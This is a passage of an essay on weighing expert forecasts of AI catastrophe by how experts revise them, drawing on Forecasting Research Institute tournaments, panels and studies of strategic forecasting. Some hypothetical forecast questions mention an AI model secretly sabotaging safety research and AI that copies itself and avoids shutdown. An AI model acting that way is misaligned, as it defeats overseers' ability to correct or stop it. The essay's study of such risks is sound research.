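Base-rate neglect, or giving too little weight to what one already knew, could cause both problems. Suppose B is at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. The new odds should be 3 to 9, or 25%. If B gives the old log-odds only half their proper weight, the old odds become 1 to 3, and the same evidence takes B to 50%. Augenblick and Rabin show that someone who does this tends to move more than a rational forecaster but end up less certain, because each new piece of evidence reduces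 the weight given to earlier evidence. Someone who exaggerates each new piece of evidence also moves too much but ends up too certain, so larger updates would make the last forecast worse.

The tournament results look more like base-rate neglect, though neither study can confirm it, because that would require knowing the right forecast on each day. Keeping older information can steady a forecast. For the 2016 US presidential election, the website FiveThirtyEight ran one model based only on polls and another that also used slower-moving information such as economic indicators, and the second made smaller updates.

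### Why scatter costs accuracy

Unnecessary changes make forecasts less accurate even if they cancel out over time. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that divides the sources of accuracy into the three parts named in its title. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low overall. Information is the part of a forecast's variation that is related to what happens. Noise is variation unrelated to what happens, for example because the forecaster was in a gloomy mood or had just read an irrelevant headline.

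The Brier score gives a simple way to see what noise costs. If a forecaster's numbers scatter randomly around a steady belief with a standard deviation of σ, then on the scale from 0 to 2

extra expected error = 2σ²

Scatter of 5 percentage points adds 0.005, but scatter of 20 points adds 0.08, which is more than half the gap between forecasters in the Good Judgment Project who made small, frequent updates and those who made large, infrequent ones.

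In slides on the model, the business school INSEAD (2023) describes reducing noise as the most consistent way to improve accuracy in the project's data. Putting people in teams and grouping the best forecasters together reduced noise and bias and improved information, while training worked almost entirely by reducing noise. The blog Commoncog quotes the researchers' rule of thumb that about half of the gains in accuracy come from reducing noise, a quarter from reducing bias and a quarter from better information.

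This may help explain why training improved accuracy, while shrinking everyone's updates by the same percentage made their last forecasts up to 4% worse. A forecaster who learns to ignore irrelevant headlines still responds to real news, whereas shrinking every update weakens that response too.

Averaging across people also helps, because their random errors partly cancel. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. A reader looking at a single expert can't average, and has to judge from the circumstances whether a large change reflected noise or information.

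### Checking a large change

A reader can start by checking what happened between the two forecasts. An expert with a good reason for a large change can usually name a new finding or an argument they had not understood before. Someone correcting a careless first number may have neither, and their other off-the-cuff numbers deserve less trust.

The size of the change should then fit the evidence. The best check is a statement the expert made before the news about how likely it would be if a catastrophe were coming and if one were not. An expert who gives those probabilities only afterwards can easily choose ones that fit the new forecast. If no earlier statement exists, other people's published forecasts of the event can give a rough upper limit on the change. Comparing the change with the evidence can also catch an expert who moved too little. Someone who calls a finding decisive but raises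 their forecast only from 1% to 2% has either exaggerated the finding or underreacted to it.

When an expert's estimate of AI risk changes greatly for a good reason, their related forecasts should change too. An expert who is more worried because AI is arriving sooner should also give earlier dates for AI capabilities. If those dates have not changed, the expert should think AI will be more dangerous once built than they previously thought. If their estimate of overall risk rises while their estimates of everything it depends on stay the same, the increase probably reflects their mood.

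Finally, the reader can wait to see whether the expert soon reverses the change. Unless it follows new evidence, a reversal suggests that the first change was too large. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a test for reversals requires deciding how long to wait, and the reader should do this in advance. A single reversal is weak evidence of overcorrection. If a rational forecaster whose estimate has just risen to 50% is equally likely to go up or down next, half of such rises will be followed by a fall. Even if people who overcorrect always reverse themselves, seeing one reversal only doubles the odds that B is one of them.

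### Two backstories for expert B

B could have reached the forecasts of 10%, 50% and 20% in very different ways, and a reader can't tell which from the numbers alone. In both stories below, B starts by estimating an 80% chance that someone builds AI more capable than people and a 12.5% chance that it then causes a catastrophe.

In the first story, B writes in January that an AI company might report that one of its models had secretly sabotaged safety research. B puts the chance of such a report this year, including false alarms, at 45% if a catastrophe is coming and 5% if not. In June a company publishes one. The likelihood ratio is 9, so B raises the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 50%. B still sees an 80% chance that someone builds the AI, but now puts the chance of catastrophe if they do at 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). In December, outside investigators trace most of the sabotage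 to a software fault, though a few cases hold up. B judges the remaining evidence 2.25 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if not. That justifies an overall probability of 20%, so B lowers the chance of catastrophe if the AI is built to 25%. Both of these very large updates were reasonable.

In the second story, B's new estimate fails every check. A new model gets a record score on a mathematics benchmark, and the next day B tells an interviewer that the risk is 50%. Other forecasters had given that score a 40% chance, which suggests that B's estimate should rise to about 25% at most. In the same interview, B repeats the earlier estimates of 80% and 12.5%, which still multiply to 10%. Six weeks later, with no new evidence, B says 20%.

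B's latest forecast may still be about right. Going from 10% to 18% was justified if the score was twice as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when one isn't. But the next time this B announces a much higher number after a striking result, the reader would do well to wait a few weeks before acting on it.

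## How AI forecasts have moved in tournaments and expert panels

Most of the evidence linking updating habits to accuracy comes from political questions that closed within months. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute has questioned superforecasters and specialists about AI, first in a tournament, then in a structured debate, and now in a regular survey. The results show how much participants changed their forecasts after hearing opposing arguments and as AI improved.

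### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and answered dozens of shorter-term questions. Rose Hadshar and the institute report 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these figures look reversed, because 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI risk. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

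Participants refined their forecasts and written reasons in teams over four stages. Because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the institute used a method called reciprocal scoring for all dates after 2030. Each person gave a forecast and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast, and those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. The institute also awarded prizes for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

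These were the median forecasts for AI:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

To raise their estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction from 0.38% to 3%, a superforecaster would need evidence about eight times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. The other side's arguments had a much smaller effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite payments for persuading others.

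Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians carefully weighing evidence about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

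Participants gave more ordinary reasons in comments on the institute's announcement. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, when the question was no longer fresh, and that teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects. The discussion may also have contained little that was new to the experts. An institute employee thought most of them had arrived with considered views, and people who have already heard an argument have no reason to update when they hear it again. Expert C's repeated 10% is hard to interpret for the same reason.

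Dropouts complicate any comparison of group medians over time. According to one commenter, 19% of the superforecasters left before the end, compared with 51% of the experts. If the most worried experts had been more likely to stay, the expert median would have risen even if nobody had changed their forecast. Changes of mind can be measured only among people who answered both times.

Changing a question's wording can also make forecasters appear to have changed their minds. In a separate survey of the public, the institute found that asking for extinction risk as odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than asking for a percentage. The effect is probably much smaller for people used to probabilities, but if a series of forecasts switches between the two formats, an apparent revision may be due to the format.

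Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' forecasts, may offer another way to choose among experts without waiting for 2100. Hadshar and the institute found that the people best at predicting others tended to give lower risks. Among superforecasters in the top fifth, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among AI experts in the top fifth, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, though that top fifth contained only five people. However, superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so a high score may partly measure familiarity.

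### What the first resolved questions showed

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

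| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 1.64 and the experts' is 1.17. The experts did better, but both groups did worse than someone who said 50% each time, who would have scored 0.5.

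If the four results count as separate surprises, multiplying the ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters' gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But the results all followed from the same rapid improvement in language models, so someone who underestimated that improvement was likely to get all four wrong. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is nearer to 3 to 1.

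Across all 38 questions, the experts had no clear advantage. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The experts had also expected more change in green technology than the superforecasters had, and their forecasts there were less accurate. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' 0.60 million.

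Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that existing trends would continue. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between the groups.

### Whether short-run skill says anything about AI risk

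The institute used the resolved questions to compare participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This is a serious problem for using updating habits to choose between high and low estimates of AI risk. In the Good Judgment Project, the size of a person's updates had a correlation of 0.45 with their error on other questions. If updating habits are related to views on AI risk only through short-run skill, their correlation with risk estimates is 0.45 times the correlation between skill and risk estimates. The result is zero if skill and risk estimates are uncorrelated, and only about 0.07 if their correlation is 0.15. Even in the second case, giving more weight to people with good updating habits would barely change the combined forecast.

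Expert A's small revisions are therefore a reason to expect A to do better than B on next year's political questions, but they give little reason to think the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20%, as A now says, rather than 10%, as C says.

The result doesn't show whether short-run skill improves long-run accuracy, which nobody can measure until the long-run questions resolve. Skilled people could be closer to the truth without giving higher or lower estimates on average, if less skilled people err about equally in both directions. In that case, skilled people's estimates should be less spread out, which researchers could check now. The test was also fairly weak, because with at most 169 people the 95% margin of error on a correlation is at least 0.15 either way, and 38 questions give only a rough measure of each person's skill.

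Evidence from outside the tournament also doesn't link forecasting skill to one view of AI risk. A comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* lists forecasters whom the blogger Scott Alexander singled out after a 2023 contest. At least two of them, the forecasting group Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus, gave higher AI risks than the average superforecaster. Comments on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* compare Samotsvety's 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 with the tournament superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe. The events differ, and Samotsvety's figure assumed no earlier AI catastrophe, but differences in definition don't easily explain such a large gap.

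The more worried experts did better on AI questions. But tournament participants agreed much more about near-term AI progress than about AI risk, so being right about progress doesn't settle the question of risk. It should still have some effect on risk estimates. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The same group put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. These figures imply a risk of about 0.11% if AGI didn't arrive by then. Someone who held these views and later came to see a 50% chance of AGI by 2070 should raise their risk estimate to about 0.55%, which is more than double the original but still far below the experts' estimate.

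### Asking in advance what would change a forecast

The institute made this kind of reasoning explicit in a second project, the one in which a concerned group began at 25% and a sceptical group at 0.1%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

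The researchers addressed several complaints about the tournament. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for near-term events that would change their minds. By the end, each group could describe the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

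Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for such events, which they called cruxes. The researchers turned 33 of these into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and developed four for forecasts of about an hour. For each crux, participants estimated the chance that it would happen and the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 if it did. The researchers then calculated the risk if it did not. Existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years.

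The table shows the median answers for five of the cruxes, all with a 2030 deadline.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Sceptics: chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their views | 20% | 6% | 32% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
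| Superforecasters change their views | 30% | 28% | 17% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 24% | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

The first question, whether AI would be shown to have dangerous abilities, was the best for bringing the groups together. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would raise their estimates about tenfold. The concerned group would be slightly reassured if years passed without one. Yet for the pair of participants that the researchers used as typical, the expected gap after the question resolves is 21.48 percentage points, down from 22.7. The sceptics thought a positive finding very unlikely, so on average they expected their estimates to change little.

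Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% could not consistently give more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. They also illustrate how informative a participant's single best question typically was. In their example, a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower that estimate to 6.2%, and would otherwise raise it to 29.7%. The estimate would move up or down by an average of 7.5 percentage points. A comparable question would move the estimate of a sceptic at 1% by about one point on average.

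One of the most informative questions for each group was whether people they respected would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly treat such a change as a sign of surprising new information. That is reasonable, but if ten sceptics raise their estimates because superforecasters raised theirs, the ten revisions are not independent reasons for concern.

### How far the participants moved

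Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median probability of catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds, as the concerned group's odds went from about 330 times the sceptics' to about 200 times. Both measures are correct, but the groups look more persuadable when the change is measured in percentage points.

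Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, while a sixth raised theirs only to correct a typing error. The sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, although their median rose.

These numbers might make the sceptics look more persuasive than they were. Three of the six concerned participants who moved said they were responding to growing attention to AI risk from governments and the public. One of these three halved a forecast of 60%. Another, who went from 21% to 18%, had not originally considered how regulation might reduce the risk. Only one of the six cited something that sounds like an argument from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose.

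These updates also show that a list of cruxes can easily omit the news that ends up changing forecasts. The concerned group's median fell by five percentage points in two months, while participants expected the answer to the best shared question to narrow the gap between the groups by only about one percentage point by 2030.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would very likely exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100 (median 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, to a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. A sceptic could therefore become much more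 worried about this century just by expecting the same dangers to arrive sooner.

### Checking whether people update as promised

With a prior statement of what would change a forecast, a reader can later judge an update without having to decide how strong the evidence was. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux, the forecaster gives P(U), P(C) and P(U | C). The remaining figure follows from the rule that today's forecast is the average of the possible later ones:

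P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / [1 − P(C)]

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, which would raise her estimate to 28%. Otherwise, her estimate should fall to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%.

If the event happens and Alice goes to 28%, she has updated as promised. If she stays at 20%, she has ignored evidence she said would matter. If she goes to 50%, she has moved about three times as far in log-odds as she said she would. If the event hasn't happened by 2030 and she still says 20%, she has missed a downward update, though there would have been no news to prompt it.

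Other news will arrive before a crux resolves, so one mismatch between a participant's predicted and actual change in forecast proves little. Most participants seem to have considered everything that a crux would suggest about the world, not just its own effect, but they could not anticipate every other development. The fairest comparison would use forecasts made just before and just after each crux resolves, for as many cruxes as possible.

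Participants may also have pictured different events when answering the same question. If they were asked what they would think if an AI resisted being shut down, a worried person might imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic might imagine a harmless case that technically met the definition. Afterwards, either could honestly say that the actual event was not what they had in mind. Question writers can address this by describing a mild and a severe version of the event and asking for a forecast under each.

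The promises themselves are not very stable either. When the concerned group gave quick forecasts on two AI incidents with large and growing death tolls, its median risk was 37% if they happened and 23% if they did not. When the group later gave about an hour of thought to a more carefully worded version, the medians were 17% and 23%. An event that had seemed alarming now seemed mildly reassuring, perhaps because participants had thought about how society would respond. A reader should probably hold them to the later promise, although the wording had changed too.

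The same check applies to events that participants had said would matter little. Neither group's median answers implied a large change in risk if AI solved novel mathematics problems by 2030. A participant who became much more worried because of such a result would be reacting more strongly than most participants had expected to.

Group medians are too crude for judging individuals, but the individual forecasts are public. The data file in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* lists each participant's conditional forecasts under an alias. If the institute asks the same 22 people for new forecasts as the questions resolve, it can calculate how closely each person's new forecast matches their earlier conditional one.

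### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Both earlier projects ended within months. The institute's current panel began in 2025 and surveys its members monthly. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it includes computer scientists, economists, people in the technology industry, superforecasters and members of the public.

The panel's eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, was the first to repeat an earlier question. In summer 2025 the panel had forecast how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Each person divided 100% probability among the levels, which gives an expected level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts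 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how the averages changed among people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. The groups converged more on this question during nine months of AI progress than they had on AI risk during four months of argument. The comparison is loose, because a technology can transform society without killing anyone. The larger convergence does fit the sceptics' statement in the adversarial collaboration that demonstrations would change their views more than theory would.

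Some individual forecasts changed more than these averages, in both directions. While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Some of those who made these larger changes had presumably learned something, but others may have just answered a difficult question differently the second time. Two surveys are not enough to distinguish these groups. A third would help, since people whose answers vary at random should tend to return towards their earlier level.

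The shared upward movement is consistent with rational updating, because all the panellists saw the same nine months of news. If that news was more impressive than most people expected, most forecasts should have risen. A rise in every survey for several years would be more suspicious, for the same reasons that expert A's four small steps are suspicious.

The panel also forecast when AGI would arrive, defining it as an affordable AI system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100, and a median date of 2047 if so. Together, these forecasts imply a 40% chance by 2047, which is half of 80%. The tournament's superforecasters had given 13% by 2070. Part of the difference probably comes from the tournament's stricter definition, which required AI to replace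 human labour fully. The two groups may also have had different members, so the comparison doesn't measure how much individual forecasters changed their views. Still, a superforecaster who took part in both and moved this far should also have raised their estimate of extinction risk.

The ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophes in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's forecast for an AI catastrophe under two assumptions about progress up to 2030.

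| Progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow case AI is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The survey gave no earlier figures, so it doesn't show whether experts revised their views. Comparing its 2% or 10% with the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 wouldn't show that experts had become less worried, because the 2022 figure was unconditional and came from about 30 people in a different project.

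The two conditional forecasts will be useful later because they help distinguish a change in an expert's view of AI progress from a change in their view of its danger. Suppose, for simplicity, that an expert considers only two cases and puts the risk at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. If the expert raises the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 75%, their overall risk estimate should double from 4% to 8%. If they instead give 20%, they must have changed their mind about something besides the speed of progress.

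### Testing updating habits on AI questions

The most useful study for weighting expert views would compare individuals' updating habits with their accuracy on AI questions, but no one seems to have done this yet. The tournament follow-up compared accuracy with beliefs about risk, and the panel's eighth survey compared early and late forecasts without scoring them.

Researchers could start with the tournament's raw data, which are public according to a comment by a member of the tournament team on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The tournament recorded forecasts at several stages, and 38 of its questions have resolved, so researchers could measure updating on half of those questions and accuracy on the other half, as Atanasov and colleagues did. But forecasters would have been responding mainly to teammates' arguments over four months, so their updates may not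 show how they respond to years of news.

The panel could provide a better record of belief revision if it repeated questions that resolve soon. The only repeated question it has published is about 2040. Because the panel asks everyone the same question on the same dates, all members have equal chances to update, and an unchanged answer means the member has reaffirmed it. The institute would need to ask each question at least three times before it resolves, keep the same identifier for each member, and record who drops out.

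The panel of 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both surveys looks large enough to detect a correlation of 0.2 between update size and accuracy, provided that accuracy is measured over a reasonable number of resolved questions. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation that size requires roughly 200 people. The geopolitical data suggest a correlation of about 0.2 when update size is measured on a single question.

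Those questions must not all measure the same thing. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would, by the end of the year, complete 80% of the time. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. If AI keeps beating expectations, the people who forecast the fastest progress will get the best scores on every question of this kind, regardless of how often they update, if at all. To measure the effect of updating, researchers would have to compare people who started with similar forecasts, and include questions where progress could easily fall short of expectations.

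## Strategic reversals and strategic consistency

Atanasov and colleagues linked small, frequent updates to accuracy in a tournament that didn't pay forecasters extra for updating or for being right, so they had little reason to fake small or frequent updates. Experts would have a reason to fake them if readers started to weight expert views by how they are revised. An expert who cares how their record looks to others can announce a new view for its effect on an audience, which is a strategic reversal, or repeat an old view for the same purpose, which is strategic consistency.

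### Looking like a fast learner

*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager whose series of investment decisions about one project reflects on their ability to learn. A manager who wants to look like a fast learner exaggerates their own information at first, but eventually becomes too conservative and won't change the investments when new information arrives.

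It seems odd that one motive should produce both mistakes. A simple example of forecasting, which is not from their paper, shows how it can. Suppose two experts start with the same estimate of when AGI will arrive, with a standard deviation of 10 years. Each year both study the evidence and form a fresh estimate, which they combine with what they already believed. The able expert's fresh estimates have a typical error of 5 years and the weaker expert's have one of about 14. If both follow Bayes' rule, their forecasts typically change by these amounts:

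| Year | Able expert | Weaker expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 years | 5.8 years |
| 2 | 3.0 years | 4.1 years |
| 3 | 1.8 years | 3.2 years |

An able expert learns a lot in the first year and has little to correct later. A large change in the first year is therefore a sign of ability, while a large change later suggests that the early information was poor. A weaker expert who wants to seem able has to change too much in the first year and too little after that. Prendergast and Stole derive this result only from the wish to look competent, without assuming that managers enjoy gambling or especially fear losses.

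Expert B's jump from 10% to 50% could be this kind of early exaggeration. B's drop to 20% is harder to explain this way, because someone protecting a reputation would have stayed at 50%. Expert C's repeated 10% would fit the later stage if C had staked a reputation on that number years ago.

The evidence on whether people become more conservative with age is mixed. *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (1995) reports that economic forecasters made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they grew older and more established. This looks like the opposite of growing more conservative, but a forecast can also become radical because the forecaster refuses to change it while everyone else changes theirs.

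### Copying able forecasters

Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996), in *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, started from the same idea as anyone who weights experts by their revisions, which is that a pattern of forecasts can reveal ability before the outcome is known. Forecasters who understand this have a reason to imitate the patterns of able forecasters, even at some cost in accuracy. A simple version of the compromise is

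announced forecast = (honest forecast + λ × able forecaster's likely forecast) / (1 + λ)

where λ is how much the forecaster cares about looking able compared with being accurate. Suppose an expert at 10% reads something that honestly moves them to 50%, but thinks an able forecaster would have gone only to 15%. If λ is 0.25, the expert announces 43%. If λ is 1, the expert announces 32.5%.

Copying of this kind should produce a pattern in the errors. For example, if able forecasters make small revisions, their copiers will revise too little, and outcomes will tend to fall beyond the revised forecasts, in the direction of the revision. More generally, forecasts should be biased towards whatever is typical of accurate forecasters. Ehrbeck and Waldmann tested this on real forecasts (from 1985–1990, according to a library record of the paper) and found the reverse, a bias towards what is typical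 of forecasters with large errors. They rejected their strategic models and concluded that the data were consistent with ordinary errors of judgment.

So copying was probably not the main source of bias among those forecasters, though some may have copied undetected. I would be more hesitant to dismiss copying as a source of bias in expert views on AI risk.

Economic forecasters soon learn how wrong they were, which gives them a reason to keep λ low. Nobody will score a forecast about 2100 for decades, so appearances matter more. Anyone can also now read that small, frequent updates are a sign of skill, and imitate them.

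Later work does find strategic behaviour in forecasts. The slides for *Biased surveys* estimate that forecasters' honest beliefs respond to news 20–30% more slowly than their posted forecasts and differ from each other by 30–100% less, where 100% would mean no honest disagreement. The estimates depend on a model of what forecasters want, because nobody can observe honest beliefs directly.

### Following the crowd

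An expert can also protect their reputation by agreeing with others. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, assumed that able managers tend to receive the same information because they all observe something true, while weak managers receive noise. Under this assumption, agreeing with other managers is a sign of ability.

Suppose half of all experts are able and always reach the same conclusion, while the rest in effect toss a coin between two conclusions. Two experts agree whenever both are able, and half the time otherwise. If the second expert agrees with the first, the chance that the second is able rises from 50% to 60%. If they disagree, it falls to 33%. A second expert who privately disagrees therefore has a reason to keep quiet. Being wrong along with others also harms a reputation less than being wrong alone.

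In the AI debate, this could lead a whole group to revise their estimates after one prominent member does, or keep everyone at the same estimate for years. Either way, readers can learn little from the later records about how those experts respond to evidence.

People may stick to their own past views for a similar reason. Falk and Zimmermann (2017), in *Consistency as a Signal of Skills*, ran an experiment in which consistent people tended to be more skilled, so others valued consistency and people acted consistently in response. Hilary and Hsu (2013), in *Analyst Forecast Consistency*, found that stock analysts whose errors were consistent moved share prices more, and that consistency mattered more than accuracy. If an analyst's forecasts are always five cents too low, investors can add the five cents back. Consistent analysts were also less likely to be demoted and more likely to be nominated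 as "All Stars", and analysts deliberately forecast too low to make their errors more consistent.

### Small changes that look diligent

When an employer expects activity, people may revise simply to show that they are working. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies and found that small adjustments often reduced accuracy, perhaps for this reason.

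*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that staff at a food manufacturer changed 91% of the forecasts their software produced. A pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time. Some changes were so small that they looked like a "calling card" left by people who wanted to show they were doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people at such meetings adjusted more of the forecasts they saw early on, then accepted the rest once they felt they had done enough. Staff probably made large adjustments only for good reasons, since senior managers might notice a big mistake.

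The researchers are partly guessing at the staff's motives. Still, an AI expert who must send a funder quarterly updates may change an estimate from 10% to 11% only because an update is due.

### How audiences treat a changed mind

Whether a reversal helps or harms an expert depends partly on the audience. Lyons, Hasell and colleagues tested this in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* in 2017, with 727 American adults and videos of Mark Lynas, an environmentalist who had campaigned against genetically modified (GM) crops before coming to support them. One group saw Lynas argue for the crops without mentioning that he had changed his mind. Another saw him list his old beliefs, call them myths and give his new ones. A third also heard how he had changed his mind. He had realised that his opposition to GM crops conflicted with his respect for climate science, and had gone back to the research.

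Viewers of either conversion video rated the arguments about 0.28 points stronger on a seven-point scale than viewers of the plain video. They did not find Lynas significantly more credible. The higher ratings were associated with a gain of 0.15 in support for GM crops, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.75. The overall gains, summed across all paths in the researchers' statistical model, were smaller, at about 0.08 for the conversion video without the explanation and 0.13 for the one with it.

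The experiment can't isolate the effect of changing one's mind. Both conversion videos rebutted opposing claims, which can make a message more persuasive whoever delivers it. Of those who saw the plain video, 54% thought Lynas had changed his mind. Participants also gave their opinion of GM crops before they rated the arguments, so those who liked the crops may have rated the arguments more generously. Lyons and colleagues cite older studies in which converts did gain credibility. In one, people rated a reformed alcoholic who spoke against alcohol more favourably than a lifelong teetotaller who did so.

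Leaders who abandon a moral position get a worse reception. *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (Kreps, Laurin and Merritt, 2017) reports 15 studies with 5,552 participants in total. In one, described in *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (Fradera, 2018), nearly 800 people read about a member of Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage. Some read a moral justification, such as justice, and others a practical one, such as cost. They rated the politician, then did so again after learning that the politician had changed position.

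Participants thought the politicians who had started with a moral position were more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than those who had started with a practical one, but no braver. Even people who agreed with the new position made these judgments, though less strongly. The effect was modest, and some of the 15 studies found no significant effect on their own. Leaders who described a personally transformative experience seemed more courageous, but no less hypocritical.

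In *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, Fritz objects that such studies leave out details people normally use to tell a sincere change of mind from an insincere one. Fritz also points out that leaders who fear a backlash may keep defending a position they have privately given up. Their public record would then show only confirmations of that position.

Neither line of research tested a change in a probability estimate. An expert who moves from 10% to 20% and explains why is probably closer to Lynas than to the politicians. Someone who has called either AI development or slowing it down a moral outrage has more to lose by changing sides.

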